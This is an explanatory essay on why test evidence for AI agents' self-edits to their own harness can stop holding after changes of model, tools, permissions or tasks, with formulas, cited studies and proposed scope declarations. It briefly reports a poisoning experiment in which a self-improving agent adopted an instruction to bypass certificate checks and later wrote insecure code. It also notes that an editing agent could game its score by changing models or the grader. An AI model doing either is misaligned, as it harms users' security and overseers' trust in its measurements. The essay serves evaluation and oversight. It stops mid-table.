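# When test evidence for an AI agent's change to itself stops holding after the model, tools, permissions or tasks shift

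## What acceptance evidence is and what it depends on

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it read files, run commands, call other programs, and continue for many steps until it finishes a task. Engineers call this software the harness. It includes the model's instructions and tools, any memory the model keeps between steps or tasks, and the control code that decides, for example, when a run ends. The language model that does the tasks inside the harness is called the executor model.

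Some agents now edit their own harness, for example by writing themselves a new instruction or rebuilding a tool. A test compares the edited agent with the unedited one, and the edit stays if the score goes up. An edit's acceptance evidence is the test results that led a person or an automatic rule to adopt it. Those results come from one model with particular tools and permissions, tested on one set of tasks. In everyday use these conditions rarely stay the same for long, so operators need to know how far the old results still apply after they change.

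Editing an agent's harness can greatly change its test score. ARC-AGI-3 is a reasoning test that puts a model into unfamiliar environments whose rules it has to work out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the same model scored 62.7% with a standard harness, in which the model carries forward the notes it chooses to keep, and 99.9% with a harness that preserves its reasoning state between requests and compacts long conversations. A score therefore applies to a particular combination of model and harness. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* likewise defines testing an agent as testing the harness and the model working together.

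### How an agent changes itself

A self-modification is a lasting edit to an agent, proposed by the agent itself or by an optimizer working on it. In most current systems the model's weights stay frozen and only the harness changes. In *Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), three language models edited the harnesses they were running in, and many of the edits were small. MiniMax M2.5 rewrote its opening instruction so that it would create a first version of the required output file as early as possible. It also switched on a rule that, after 50 tool messages, instructs the agent to stop repeating a failed path. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B added an instruction never to retry a failed command with the same parameters.

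Their procedure is a good example of how adoption works. The agent attempts a set of tasks, and the system groups the failures by cause. The same model then reads these groups and proposes several narrow edits, each aimed at one cause. Each edited agent is tested on the tasks that prompted the edits and on a held-out set whose runs the proposing model never sees. The unedited agent runs on both sets under the same conditions as a baseline. An edit is kept if the number of passed tasks rises on at least one set and falls on neither. Many systems are less strict. According to *PACE* (2026), the usual rule is to keep any candidate whose score on a small held-out set went up, which with noisy scores also admits candidates that improved only by chance.

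An early system of this kind, the Darwin Gödel Machine, applied the loop to an agent's whole codebase. It is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is beneficial. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, judged such proofs impossible in practice and used benchmark results instead. Their main run began with one simple coding agent and lasted 80 rounds. In each round the system picked a parent from an archive of agents, favouring high scorers with few descendants. The parent read the logs of its own test runs, proposed one new feature and wrote it into its own code to produce a child. The system first tested the child on 10 programming tasks. If the child could still edit code, the system tested it on 50 more, and it tested the strongest candidates on 200 in total.

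A child agent entered the archive if it compiled and could still edit a codebase, even when it scored below its parent. Its score only affected how often the system would build on it. Zhang and colleagues kept weaker agents because a weak version can lead to a better one, and the ancestry of their best agent includes two dips in performance. That agent solved 50.0% of the tasks the run used from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of reported issues in Python projects, compared with 20.0% for the starting agent.

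### A difference under fixed conditions

Those two percentages show only that, with that model, those tools and that sandbox, the evolved agent solved 30 percentage points more of those tasks than the original. Neither percentage alone would be evidence for the changes, since an agent can score 50% because the tasks are easy or the model is strong.

To attribute a difference in results to an edit, researchers keep everything else the same. In the Self-Harness experiments, Zhang and colleagues fixed the model, its decoding settings, the budget, the tool set, the environment and the grader. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026) describes a system that enforces this by denying the agent that edits the harness write access to the grader, the logging and the model settings. Otherwise the agent could raise its score by switching to another model or giving itself more reasoning. But an experiment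 that never varies the model provides no evidence about other models, and the same is true of every other condition it keeps fixed.

The Darwin Gödel Machine illustrates how much a change of model can matter. After the search, Zhang and colleagues ran the starting agent and the best evolved agent on two models that the search had not used for that benchmark. The two agents scored 23.0% and 33.0% with o3-mini, and 19.0% and 59.5% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the improvements generalize across models, which seems right about the direction of the effect, but its size varied. The gain was 30 points with the original model, 10 with o3-mini and 40.5 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The starting agent's score hardly changed, so nobody could have predicted the new gain from it. These gains are also totals for a long line of accumulated edits, so they would not reveal whether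 some individual edits did nothing on o3-mini or made things worse.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor system and notes as a limitation that its results come from fixed task distributions, frozen models and fixed evaluation protocols.

Four conditions describe the situation in which an agent earned its acceptance evidence:

| Condition | What it covers | In the Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench run |
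|---|---|---|
| Executor model | The language model that does the tasks, including its version and settings | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) |
| Tools | The actions the agent can call | At the start, a shell and a file-editing tool |
| Permissions | What those actions can reach and alter | A sandbox with strict time limits, limited network access and no ability to modify the host |
| Tasks | The kinds of work and how often each one comes up | Issues in Python repositories |

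Tools and permissions are easy to confuse. A shell is the same tool in a throwaway container and on a company's live server, but a command can do far more damage on the server. The evidence also depends on graders and budgets, which are part of the test procedure. A team that changes its grader changes the measurement, even if the agent's situation stays the same.

### Silent carry-over

In a hypothetical example, a coding agent often declares a repair finished without checking it, so it proposes adding a rule to its own instructions that it must run the tests before finishing. In a sandbox, on 200 repairs to Python projects, the agent succeeds 100 times without the rule and 118 times with it, so its operators keep the rule. A gain of this sort is realistic. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026), a review of systems that edit their own harnesses, lists preventing agents from finishing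 before they verify their work among the edits with the largest gains on coding and terminal benchmarks.

Some months later the operators upgrade the model. The old result still shows that the old model tended to stop too early and that the rule corrected it, but it doesn't show whether the new model has the same habit. If the new model runs the tests unprompted, the rule adds nothing except perhaps some duplicated work. A rise in the agent's overall score after the upgrade would measure the difference between the two models, though the operators may well take it as a good sign for the rule. To learn whether the rule still helps, they would have to compare the new model's results with and without it.

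Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a harness that periodically cleared the model's context (the text it has in view) because Claude Sonnet 4.5 would stop work prematurely as it neared the context limit. Claude Opus 4.5 didn't do this, so the resets had become "dead weight". In a separate post on harness design for long-running applications, Anthropic argues that each component of a harness encodes an assumption about what the model cannot do alone, and that these assumptions stop holding as models improve. In one case from that post, the value of a second agent that checked the first one's work depended on both the model and the task. The checker improved results on tasks at the edge of the model's ability but was overhead on easier ones, and the next model could handle harder tasks without it.

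Next, the coding agent in the example gains write access to production, the live system that customers use. During the original test, running the test suite took a little time but could do no damage, because every attempt took place in a disposable copy. Many real test suites create and delete records, so an agent that has production credentials and runs the tests before finishing might run them against the live database. The 18 extra repairs don't show that this is safe, because the sandbox had no live database to damage and the grader only checked whether the repair worked. The rule may still produce better repairs, perhaps by the same margin, but the original test didn't measure its other effects.

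Finally, the work moves from Python repairs to data pipelines, programs that collect records from several sources, transform them and load them somewhere else. A bug in a Python library usually comes with tests that fail before the repair and pass after it. Pipelines often have few tests, and those can pass even when the output contains duplicated rows or last week's prices. The rule might then seldom apply, and it might do damage if a passing test leads the agent to stop when it would otherwise have looked at the data. The old result is still decent evidence for whatever part of the new work involves repairing well-tested Python code, but for the rest it is little more than a reason to try the rule again.

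After all three shifts, the operators lack evidence about whether the rule is still a good one. It could even be more valuable than before. If they keep treating the original test as valid without checking, they are engaged in silent carry-over.

It is easy to keep relying on old test results after the model changes, partly because nothing breaks. A prompt file containing an adopted rule keeps working with the new model. Modular design also makes the model easier to swap. *HarnessX* (2026) presents a system that builds an agent by binding a harness configuration to a model configuration, and an operator can replace either one alone. An operator who replaces only the model keeps every edit that the old model's results justified. Once a team has adopted a change, it also normally stops running the baseline, so it no longer has the comparison that would show the gain was lost.

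### Helping and doing no harm

Acceptance evidence may support two claims: that the change helps with tasks the agent used to fail, and that it does no harm on tasks the agent used to get right. Anthropic recommends separate tests for the two. Capability tests consist of tasks the agent struggles with and start from a low pass rate, while regression tests consist of tasks it already handles and should pass nearly every time. A test set of only hard tasks can hardly reveal harm, because the agent passed few of them before the change.

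*Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) provides the best direct evidence that a change can improve the failure it targets while making something else worse. Agents wrote behavioural rules for themselves after failures, and an external gate determined which rules were kept. Where possible, the gate replayed up to three earlier failures and up to two protected cases, which were past sessions in which the agent had scored well on at least some measures. On scores from 0 to 1, a rule had to raise its target measure by at least 0.05 on one of the failures, and no measure on any replayed case could fall by 0.05 or more. Across 16 runs, the gate rejected 383 rules after replay. Of these, 211 had improved the failure that prompted them but made something else worse, so a gate that checked only for improvement on the target would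 have accepted them.

That is 55% of the rejected rules, not of all proposed rules, so it does not show that most self-written rules are harmful. Some of the 211 may also be noise, because agents vary from run to run and Tayebati and colleagues did not measure how often a second replay would have agreed with the first. The opposite error, accepting a harmful rule, worries me more because of their design than their numbers, since the design checks at most two protected cases and cannot detect damage anywhere else. When no replay is possible, the gate instead checks the next three sessions for the original failure. That trial includes no protected cases, so passing it is some evidence that a rule helps but no evidence that it is harmless.

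Totals can also hide harm. Under the Self-Harness rule, an edit that fixes six held-out tasks and breaks six others leaves the held-out count unchanged, so it passes if the other set improves. By contrast, context resets had stopped helping on Opus 4.5 but, as far as Anthropic reports, broke nothing, although they still used time and tokens.

A change may also cause harm that the grader doesn't measure. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Roesner and Kohno planted tasks with self-signed security certificates in a benchmark for the Hyperagents system. The system responded by adding a standing instruction to bypass certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on ordinary tasks, even after further rounds on a clean benchmark. Pu and colleagues therefore treat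 whether an improvement is valid and whether it preserves constraints as separate questions.

Researchers differ on how much harm is acceptable. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, count an adoption as reliable if it raises expected reward averaged over all the tasks users bring, which allows losses on some tasks as long as the gains outweigh them. The gate of Tayebati and colleagues rejects a rule for any loss beyond its margin, whatever the gains. The averaging standard seems reasonable for an agent in a sandbox, where a bad repair only means another attempt. It fits much less well once the agent can write to production, where 18 extra repairs do not make up for one deleted customer table.

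## How a measured gain can shrink or reverse

If a change is judged by whether its gains outweigh its losses across tasks, its value depends partly on how many tasks the agent already gets right. An agent that fails most of its tasks has many failures for the change to fix and few successes for it to break. As the agent improves, it has fewer failures to fix and more successes to break, so the change can start to do net harm even though it behaves exactly as it did in the test.

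### Rescues, regressions and the baseline

Suppose an operator runs the same tasks with and without a change to the agent. A task is a rescue if it fails without the change and succeeds with it, and a regression if the reverse happens. The gain in success rate is the share of all tasks that are rescues minus the share that are regressions. Tasks with the same result both times don't affect the gain.

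Let p₀ be the baseline's success rate. The rescue rate, r, is the share of the baseline's failures that the change turns into successes, and the regression rate, q, is the share of its successes that the change turns into failures. Failures make up 1 − p₀ of all tasks, so rescues make up (1 − p₀)r of them and regressions make up p₀q. This gives:

gain = (1 − p₀)r − p₀q

*TransHarness* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derives this formula for changes to coding agents. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) states the same formula for any extra model call that revises an existing answer. The formula holds exactly for any set of paired results, whatever the model or the tasks.

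Suppose a change fixes 20% of the tasks the baseline fails (r = 0.2) and breaks 10% of the tasks it solves (q = 0.1). On a test of 100 tasks, if the baseline solves 50, the change fixes 10 of the 50 failures and breaks 5 of the 50 successes, a gain of 5 points. If the baseline solves 80, the change fixes 4 of the 20 failures and breaks 8 of the 80 successes, a loss of 4 points. The gain is zero when the baseline solves a fraction r/(r + q) of the tasks, which is two thirds here. At these rates, every 10-point rise in the baseline reduces the gain by 3 points.

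A better model can therefore turn a good change into a bad one even if r and q stay the same. In this example, the upgrade raises the agent's score from 55% to 76%, but the new model would have scored 80% without the change. Adopting a series of edits can have the same effect, because each successful edit raises the baseline that all the others have to improve on.

For a positive gain, r must exceed q multiplied by p₀/(1 − p₀), a requirement that becomes severe at high baselines. Reitich points out that the multiplier is 3 at a baseline of 75% and 19 at 95%. At 95%, a change that breaks more than about 5.3% of the agent's successes lowers the overall success rate even if it fixes every failure.

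Total scores don't show how close a change is to its break-even point. In the earlier example of a coding agent that must run the tests before finishing, the baseline succeeded on 100 of 200 repairs and the edited agent on 118. The rule might have fixed 20 failed repairs and broken 2 successful ones, or fixed 40 and broken 22. If the same proportions held for a new model with an 80% baseline, the rule would gain 2.4 percentage points in the first case and lose 9.6 in the second. Reitich gives a published case in which a round of self-correction reduced GPT-4's correct answers from 191 to 183 out of 200. It could have corrected anywhere from 0 to 9 wrong answers and spoiled 8 to 17 right ones. To calculate how often a change fixes failures and breaks successes, an operator needs each task's result with and without the change.

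Even paired results can mislead, because agents vary from run to run. Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of success on every task and a change has no effect. If the operator runs each task once without the change and once with it, about 80% of the first round's failures will succeed in the second round and about 20% of its successes will fail, giving r = 0.8 and q = 0.2. The formula correctly gives a gain of zero, but an operator who treated these rates as properties of the change and applied them to a baseline of 50% would wrongly predict a gain of 30 percentage points. Some of the 44 rescues and 33 regressions that Xia and colleagues counted in 339 paired runs presumably come from this variation. Running each task several times under both conditions and comparing its average success reduces the problem.

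### When the two rates move as well

Holding r and q fixed isolates the effect of the baseline, but it isn't a forecast. A stronger model may solve the easy failures by itself, leaving only those the change cannot fix, which lowers r. It may also follow an instruction more reliably, which could raise r, or raise q if the instruction is bad.

Reitich gives an example of how much the rates of correcting wrong answers and spoiling right ones can change. On 500 arithmetic problems, one language model received another model's worked solution and then answered the problem itself. When Mistral received solutions from Llama 3.2, it corrected 263 of its 327 wrong answers and spoiled 10 of its 173 right ones, and its accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2%. With the roles reversed, Llama 3.2 corrected 32 of 81 wrong answers and spoiled 114 of 419 right ones, and its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. Llama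 3.2's higher baseline alone doesn't explain the loss, because at Mistral's two rates its accuracy would have risen by about 8 points instead of falling by 16. Reversing the roles also changed the quality of the worked solutions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a model swap.

The rates also depend on the mix of tasks. Reitich grouped the arithmetic problems by how many layers of operations they contained, and used rates measured on some problems to predict Mistral's accuracy on others. When the mix stayed the same, predictions from a single pair of rates for all groups were off by an average of 0.8 percentage points. When the new problems all came from one group, the average error was 7.1 points. Using separate rates for each group cut that to 3.8 points, so an operator who expects the mix to change has good reason to record results by task type. However, each group contains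 fewer tasks, which makes its rates noisier.

Additional context can raise the regression rate even when the model and tasks stay the same. In another of Reitich's experiments, Llama 3.2 revised 357 programs that already passed their tests, and it broke 28 of them. When the same request also included material written by Mistral, it broke 100. An agent that gains a memory file or starts receiving a new tool's output could have a similar problem, though this experiment tested single revisions, not agents. It also used only passing programs, so it could not measure whether the extra material helped with failing ones.

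### How often a change acts, and what it does then

Many changes affect only some runs. One of the self-written rules described earlier only takes effect after 50 tool messages, so it can't influence a run that ends after 20. Xia and colleagues therefore separate a gain into two factors. Exposure, a, is the share of runs in which the change affects what the agent does. Value, v, is the average difference the change makes to the outcome in those runs.

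Their derivation imagines running the agent twice on each task, with and without the change, using the same random choices both times. The two runs are identical until the change first acts. If it never acts, they end the same way and contribute nothing to the difference, so the gain is simply a × v. The gains in an old and a new setting then differ by a_new × v_new − a_old × v_old. Adding and subtracting a_new × v_old and regrouping gives:

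new gain − old gain = (a_new − a_old) × v_old + a_new × (v_new − v_old)

The first term is the part that comes from the change acting more or less often, and the second comes from the change helping more or less when it acts.

Suppose the coding agent's operators turn their rule into a check in the control code that triggers only if the agent tries to finish without running the tests. The table shows invented cases.

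| Situation | Exposure | Value when exposed | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | 40% of runs | +15 points | +6 points |
| A new model usually runs the tests unprompted | 10% | +15 points | +1.5 points |
| New tasks have weaker tests | 40% | +5 points | +2 points |
| New tasks have misleading tests | 40% | −5 points | −2 points |
| New model and misleading tests | 10% | −5 points | −0.5 points |

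The 4.5-point loss in the second row comes entirely from lower exposure, and the 4-point loss in the third entirely from lower value. Lower exposure can shrink a gain to nothing but cannot make it negative. A gain reverses only if the change does harm, on average, in the runs where it acts. Exposure also limits the effect on the score, since a check that acts in 10% of runs can't change the success rate by more than 10 points.

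When both factors change, the split between them depends partly on which one the derivation changes first. In the last row, the formula changes exposure first and attributes a loss of 4.5 points to exposure and 2 points to value. If it changed value first, it would attribute a loss of 8 points to value and a gain of 1.5 points to exposure, because a harmful check does less damage when it acts less often. The total loss is 6.5 points either way.

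The rescue formula also applies within the exposed runs (those that trigger the check), using their own success rate as the baseline. The original value of 15 points could have come from a baseline of 50% in these runs, with r = 0.4 and q = 0.1. If that baseline rises to 80% and r and q stay the same, the check's value falls to zero. A check that activates mostly in runs that are about to fail is safer than one that activates everywhere, because it puts fewer successes at risk.

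Exposure is much easier to monitor than value. The harness can count how often a check activates, but operators need runs without the check to learn whether the activations help. The count is also useless for a standing instruction, which the agent receives in every run. Xia and colleagues therefore assign such an instruction an exposure of 1, so any difference between settings has to come from its value.

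Data in *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) suggest that the two factors can behave differently across models. The study tested agents with skills, which are written procedures that an agent can load when needed. Qwen3-32B, the weakest of six models, loaded at least one skill in only 25% of its runs. In one case it identified the right skill but placed the request inside a larger action, so the environment didn't recognize the request and never supplied the skill's text.

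Qwen3-235B and Claude Opus 4.6 both loaded skills in about 96% of their runs. A language model acting as judge found that Qwen3-235B followed the loaded skill in 35% of those runs and Opus 4.6 in 76%. An operator who replaced Opus 4.6 with Qwen3-235B and monitored only skill loading would see almost no difference. Following a skill doesn't guarantee a benefit, since the skill may contain bad advice, but a skill the agent doesn't follow is unlikely to help much.

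The gains in the same study also depended on where the model started. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen3-235B gained 19.3 points from a baseline of 20.7%, while Opus 4.6 gained 2.6 points from 74.2%. Lin and colleagues interpret small gains among strong models as a ceiling effect, since few failures remain to fix. That seems to explain only part of the difference. Qwen3-235B's gain equals 24% of its baseline failures, and the same proportion would have given Opus 4.6 about 6 points. Opus 4.6's remaining failures may have been harder to fix, or the new skills may have made it fail more tasks it had previously solved; the totals can't distinguish these. Qwen3-32B gained only 4.4 points from a baseline of 3.6%, so a low baseline doesn't ensure a large gain. Each model's skills developed from its own runs, so these figures don't show what would happen to one fixed change after a model swap.

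### Guarantees that allow for some drift

The formulas so far give the loss once an operator has measured the new rates. Cai and colleagues instead ask how large a gain a test can guarantee, and how much of that guarantee remains if the tasks later differ. They score each output from 0 to 1 and call the average over all user tasks the agent's expected reward.

Their Two-Gate rule sets two requirements for a change. The improvement on tasks that the current agent fails, weighted by how often it fails, must reach a threshold τ. The average change on tasks that it already handles, in either direction, must not exceed a limit δ. The rule then assumes the worst about those tasks and treats the whole permitted change as a loss. It also subtracts allowances for sampling error, and it accepts the change only if something is left:

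margin = τ − ε_L − (1 − Z + ε_Z)(δ + ε_D)

Here Z is the measured failure rate, and ε_L, ε_Z and ε_D are the error allowances for the improvement, the failure rate and the change on handled tasks. If Z = 0.51, τ = 0.14, δ = 0.04, ε_L = 0.03, ε_Z = 0.01 and ε_D = 0.06, the margin is 0.14 − 0.03 − 0.50 × 0.10 = 0.06. If the sampling conditions hold, the probability of accepting a change whose true gain is below its margin is at most β, a small number the operators choose in advance.

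Guaranteeing a margin of 6 points takes a lot of data. By the formula that Cai and colleagues use, estimating the failure rate to within one point with 95% confidence takes roughly 18,400 independent tasks, and the other allowances require data of their own. They also offer a less conservative rule, Measured-margin, which replaces the full permitted change with the average decrease measured on the tasks the agent handled, plus an error allowance, so a change that breaks little is no longer penalized by the full permitted amount.

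Either rule needs fresh reference data after each adopted edit, because the stored records show which tasks the previous agent failed and were also used to help select its successor. Adopting one edit therefore makes part of the old evidence unusable for judging the next, even if nothing outside the agent changes.

Cai and colleagues account for changes in tasks using the total variation distance, which measures how far two distributions of tasks differ on a scale from 0 to 1. When tasks are sorted into categories, it is half the sum of the absolute differences between the categories' shares. If the work goes from 80% Python repairs and 20% data pipelines to 60% and 40%, the distance is 0.2. Because the reward for each task is between 0 and 1, a shift of this size changes any one agent's expected reward by at most 0.2.

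Their Theorem 10 applies this to a series of updates, comparing the final agent on the final tasks with the original agent on the original tasks. With high probability, the improvement is at least the sum of the margins of all adopted changes minus the sum of the task drifts. For example, suppose an agent adopts two changes with 6-point margins over ten rounds, and the tasks drift by 0.01, or 1 point, in each round. The lower bound on its improvement is then 12 − 10 = 2 points. Drift is subtracted even in rounds when the agent adopts no change. If the task mix moves away and later returns to where it started, both movements are still subtracted.

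Theorem 10 is about the agent's overall score. If harder tasks arrive, that score may fall even though every adopted change helps as much as before. The theorem therefore does not set a lower limit on how much the changes help on the new tasks.

A test's tasks can differ from the real ones from the start, even if users' needs never change. Lemma 11 measures this mismatch as the largest difference, for any agent the update might involve, between expected reward on the test's tasks and on the real ones. The mismatch is at most the total variation distance between the two task distributions. The lemma subtracts the mismatch twice, because the test may have underrated the old agent and overrated the new one, each by that amount. A mismatch of 0.03 is therefore enough to use up a guaranteed 6-point margin: 0.06 − 2 × 0.03 = 0.

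Suppose a change lets an agent do 6 of 100 test tasks that it used to fail, and breaks none. In real use, the tasks are the same except that three of those six are replaced by three that the old agent could do and the changed agent cannot. Only 3% of the tasks differ, but the gain falls from six tasks to zero, because the change now fixes three tasks and breaks three. Each replaced task can reduce the gain by two, so an operator who wants to know how much of a change's gain is guaranteed to survive a later shift in the tasks has to subtract twice the total variation distance.

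The calculation above also assumes that the rule is certain to accept the change, that it never accepts a bad one, and that the real tasks don't drift between updates. In full, Lemma 11 averages the margin over accepted and rejected cases, then subtracts the drift between updates and 2β for wrong acceptances. With β = 0.05, the 2β deduction is 10 points, which is more than a 6-point margin even before accounting for any mismatch.

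Finally, a successful change can alter the tasks people give the agent. If the coding agent becomes reliable at small repairs, developers may start to send it larger ones. Corollary 14 compares the old agent on the original tasks with the new agent on the tasks people give it after adapting, and deducts the distance between the two sets of tasks once. A distance of 0.06 would use up the 6-point margin. Operators need an upper limit on this distance before deployment, when nobody has yet observed it, which Cai and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. Theorem 10's drift already includes task shifts caused by the agent's change, along with changes from outside, so Theorem 10 needs no separate deduction for them.

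### What the bounds cannot establish

All these deductions assume that the tasks shift in the most damaging way possible. If the deduction exceeds the margin, the bound no longer guarantees a gain, but it isn't evidence of a loss either. Xia and colleagues developed changes on one set of tasks and tested them on two benchmarks whose mixes of task types and application domains were at distances of 0.47 to 0.92 from the original set's. Deductions that large would exceed any gain of a few points. They still measured gains on both benchmarks, although the confidence intervals they report for the full benchmarks include zero.

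An experiment by Cai and colleagues shows that strict validation can reject real improvements even when nothing shifts. Three methods of proposing harness changes produced 288 outputs on a set of data-science programming problems, and a related validation rule passed only 2 of them. On separate tasks, with three runs of each, between 26% and 39% of the outputs, depending on the method, had estimated effects that met the target for improvement and stability. Those estimates are noisy and probably include some lucky results. But for one rejected change, additional runs supported a gain of at least 5.6 points on the separate tasks with 95% confidence. The estimated improvement in its original test was large enough, but the test was too small to confirm it.

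The guarantees also apply to averages, so a small group of users can lose a lot even when the average is good. If the average change is limited to 0.04, the average change for a group that makes up 5% of the work the agent used to handle could still be as large as 0.8. Cai and colleagues describe a stricter limit that protects every group above a chosen size, but enforcing it takes more data, and smaller groups require more still.

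The meaning of a margin also depends on how closely the score tracks an output's real worth. Cai and colleagues show that if the score is within some fixed amount of the real worth on every task, the guaranteed gain in real worth is the margin minus twice that amount. This guarantee is useful when the grader is slightly too generous. But when the grader misses a harm entirely, such as the deleted customer table, the score may be 1 when the real worth is 0, and the deduction exceeds any possible margin.

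None of the three drift deductions covers a change of model, because Cai and colleagues hold the language model fixed and the distances in their bounds compare only tasks. If an operator replaces the model and keeps the same tasks, the measured drift is zero and so are all three deductions, even though the change with r = 0.2 and q = 0.1 could have gone from a gain of 5 points to a loss of 4.

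## Writing down the scope of an acceptance

An operator's own records, like the drift calculation, may fail to show a model swap. If a test log gives the score of 118 out of 200 but not the model version tested, nobody can tell whether the model has since changed.

A scope declaration lists the model, tools, permissions and tasks for which operators claim the acceptance evidence holds. They write it when they adopt a change. If any of these conditions moves outside the declared range, the operators suspend the acceptance, meaning they treat the change as unsupported until they retest it.

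### A complete declaration

The table shows an invented declaration for the rule that makes a coding agent run the tests before finishing. In this example, the rule fixed 20 failed repairs and broke 2 successful ones.

| Field | Entry | Reason for recording it |
|---|---|---|
| Change | The instruction to run the tests before finishing, first wording | A reworded instruction is a new change |
| Claim | The agent completes 9 points more of these repairs (95% interval: 4.6 to 13.4) and breaks 2 of 100 earlier successes. No claim about effects outside the sandbox | Nobody can later stretch the result to harms that the test didn't measure |
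| Executor model and provider | Model A, version of 14 May 2026, through its developer's own service | Another version may lack the habit that the rule corrects |
| Decoding settings | Temperature 0.7, high reasoning effort | The same model behaves differently under other settings |
| Harness and tools | Harness build 212, shell 2.1, file editor 1.8, memory empty at the start | Another edit may already do the rule's job, or conflict with it |
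| Permissions | Disposable container, write access to a copy of the repository, no network, no production credentials | The same command can do more damage with more access |
| Data snapshot | Repositories and software libraries as of 1 May 2026 | A library update can change which tests pass |
| Task source and mix | 200 closed issues from the company's Python projects, which the agent had not seen when it proposed the rule; 70% one-file repairs, 30% larger ones | Gains differ between kinds of task |
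| Baseline | The same agent without the rule, on the same tasks: 100 of 200 | The gain is a difference between two results |
| Checker | Hidden tests, version 3, which the agent cannot read or edit | A new checker changes the measurement |
| Resource limits | 60 minutes and 2 million tokens per repair | Running the tests uses up some of both |

The interval in the claim treats the 200 repairs as independent. Temperature controls how much randomness the model uses in choosing its next words.

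The model entry needs a dated version because providers often let customers call a model by a general name that later points to a newer version. Even a precise name may be wrong if an intermediary service routes requests to a different model. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Calibration under Deployment Change*, argue that a provider label in a report isn't enough evidence of which model ran. They would mark an unverified identity as unverified, which seems better than leaving the field blank or guessing.

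Data can change in ways a person would hardly notice. Liu and colleagues compared copies of a product catalogue used in shopping tasks. In two matched pairs of 26 rows, every product code had changed while names, prices and descriptions stayed the same. They did not establish whether this caused failures, but a stored procedure that looked up products by code could well break.

The checker needs its own version number. When Liu and colleagues rescored 19 old shopping outputs, passes rose from 10 to 12, although the agent had done nothing new. The result also depends on which checker is used. In a synthetic financial reporting exercise, 50 of 60 records met all the requirements. Another five passed a check of the numbers but failed the full requirements, two because of identities and three because of disputed date rules.

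Resource limits are easy to leave out of the scope because they look like an accounting matter. Suppose an accepted rule tells the agent to run a test suite that takes 15 minutes. With an hour per repair, the agent has time to run it, but if operators later cut the limit to 20 minutes, the tests may use up the time the agent needs to write the repair. A rule that once helped would then cause failures, even with the same model, tools and tasks.

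### The destination contract and the scope fingerprint

Liu and colleagues propose a fuller procedure for agents that move to a new model, tool set or group of users. It begins with a destination contract, a versioned set of requirements for the new deployment. The contract has six parts:

- a set of mandatory tests
- the real end-to-end paths that must work, and the state each should leave behind
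- hard rules, which a good score elsewhere cannot offset
- minimum quality levels
- the authorized users, with their roles and permissions
- limits on resources

The operators set these conditions before anyone starts optimizing candidate agents. If a requirement changes for a legitimate reason, they issue a new version of the contract and report results under it separately. Otherwise, a team could drop a requirement its agent keeps failing to meet and record the higher score as progress.

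When an agent moves to a new setting, the operators mark each requirement as one to preserve, transform, add or retire. If a coding agent moves from Python repairs to data pipelines, they might preserve the rule against editing the tests, transform "the tests pass" into "the tests pass and the output matches the source records", and add a ban on duplicated rows. They need authorization to retire a requirement, so that none can simply disappear during the move.

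The scope fingerprint records the conditions behind a set of results. It covers the model and provider identifiers, decoding and routing settings, harness and tool versions, data snapshots, reference answers, contract, checker and resource policy. Liu and colleagues also keep separate histories for changes to the contract, corrections to the checker and improvements to the agent, because all three can raise a score.

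Most fields in the coding agent's declaration match something in the fingerprint or the contract. The main exception is the baseline. An agent qualifies under the contract if it meets the requirements, with no comparison to an unedited agent, so it could qualify while carrying a dozen self-written rules that no longer do anything. Liu and colleagues treat the benefit of an adaptation as a separate question, which requires a comparison with the unadapted agent. A declaration about a particular self-modification needs that comparison from the start.

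Each requirement in their procedure is marked PASS, FAIL, UNKNOWN or NOT RUN. UNKNOWN means that someone ran the check but the evidence was insufficient or conflicting, and NOT RUN means that nobody ran it. A mandatory requirement marked UNKNOWN or NOT RUN prevents a claim of full qualification. A mock (a simulated tool response) never counts as a pass for the real path, and neither does a missing run.

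One of their own data sets shows why missing runs need a separate state. An agent attempted 57 online shopping tasks three times each, but a usage quota interrupted 132 of the 171 attempts. Of the 39 that ran, 27 returned the correct links, a success rate of 69% among the attempts that ran and 16% among all attempts. The 16% rate counts the interrupted attempts as failures by the agent, while the 69% rate covers only 13 of the 57 tasks. Recording the 132 attempts as NOT RUN shows that most of the evidence is missing.

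The rule on mocks makes dangerous permissions hard to test. A simulated database can't provide evidence that the coding agent is safe with production credentials, but testing it on the live database would be reckless. Operators can leave that requirement at NOT RUN and withhold the permission. They could also do a real run with a production account that cannot delete or alter records, though this would only support a claim about that account.

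Liu and colleagues have not shown that their procedure produces more acceptable work for a given cost than strong existing methods. They describe it as a proposal, and none of the pilots they report implements all of it. They set out controlled experiments to test it but have not run them, and they accept that a simpler method may be enough. The records from their older studies also fall short of what they now recommend, because model names conflict between metadata and logs and one manifest is empty.

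The case for a declaration rests mainly on argument. It is strong for fields that software can log automatically, such as versions and settings, because they take little effort to record and nobody can recognize a shift without them. It is weaker for expert reference answers and assessments by real users, which take skilled labour. Even a careful declaration can contain a wrong rule or leave out someone the agent affects.

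### Choosing how wide to make the scope

The coding agent's declaration covers only one version of the model and exact versions of the tools, so any update takes the agent outside it. If the model changes every month and each of the two tools every quarter, the operators face 20 suspensions a year. The original test attempted each of 200 repairs with and without the rule, so repeating it for every suspension would take 8,000 runs a year. A team in this position will probably start ignoring suspensions, which would bring back silent carry-over and add paperwork.

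A wider declaration lasts longer but needs more evidence. The next table widens the example one condition at a time. A staging database is a test copy of the production database.

| Scope after each step | Extra tests | Runs added |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, Python repairs, sandbox | The original test | 400 |
| Also Model B | The same 200 repairs on Model B, with and without the rule | 400 |
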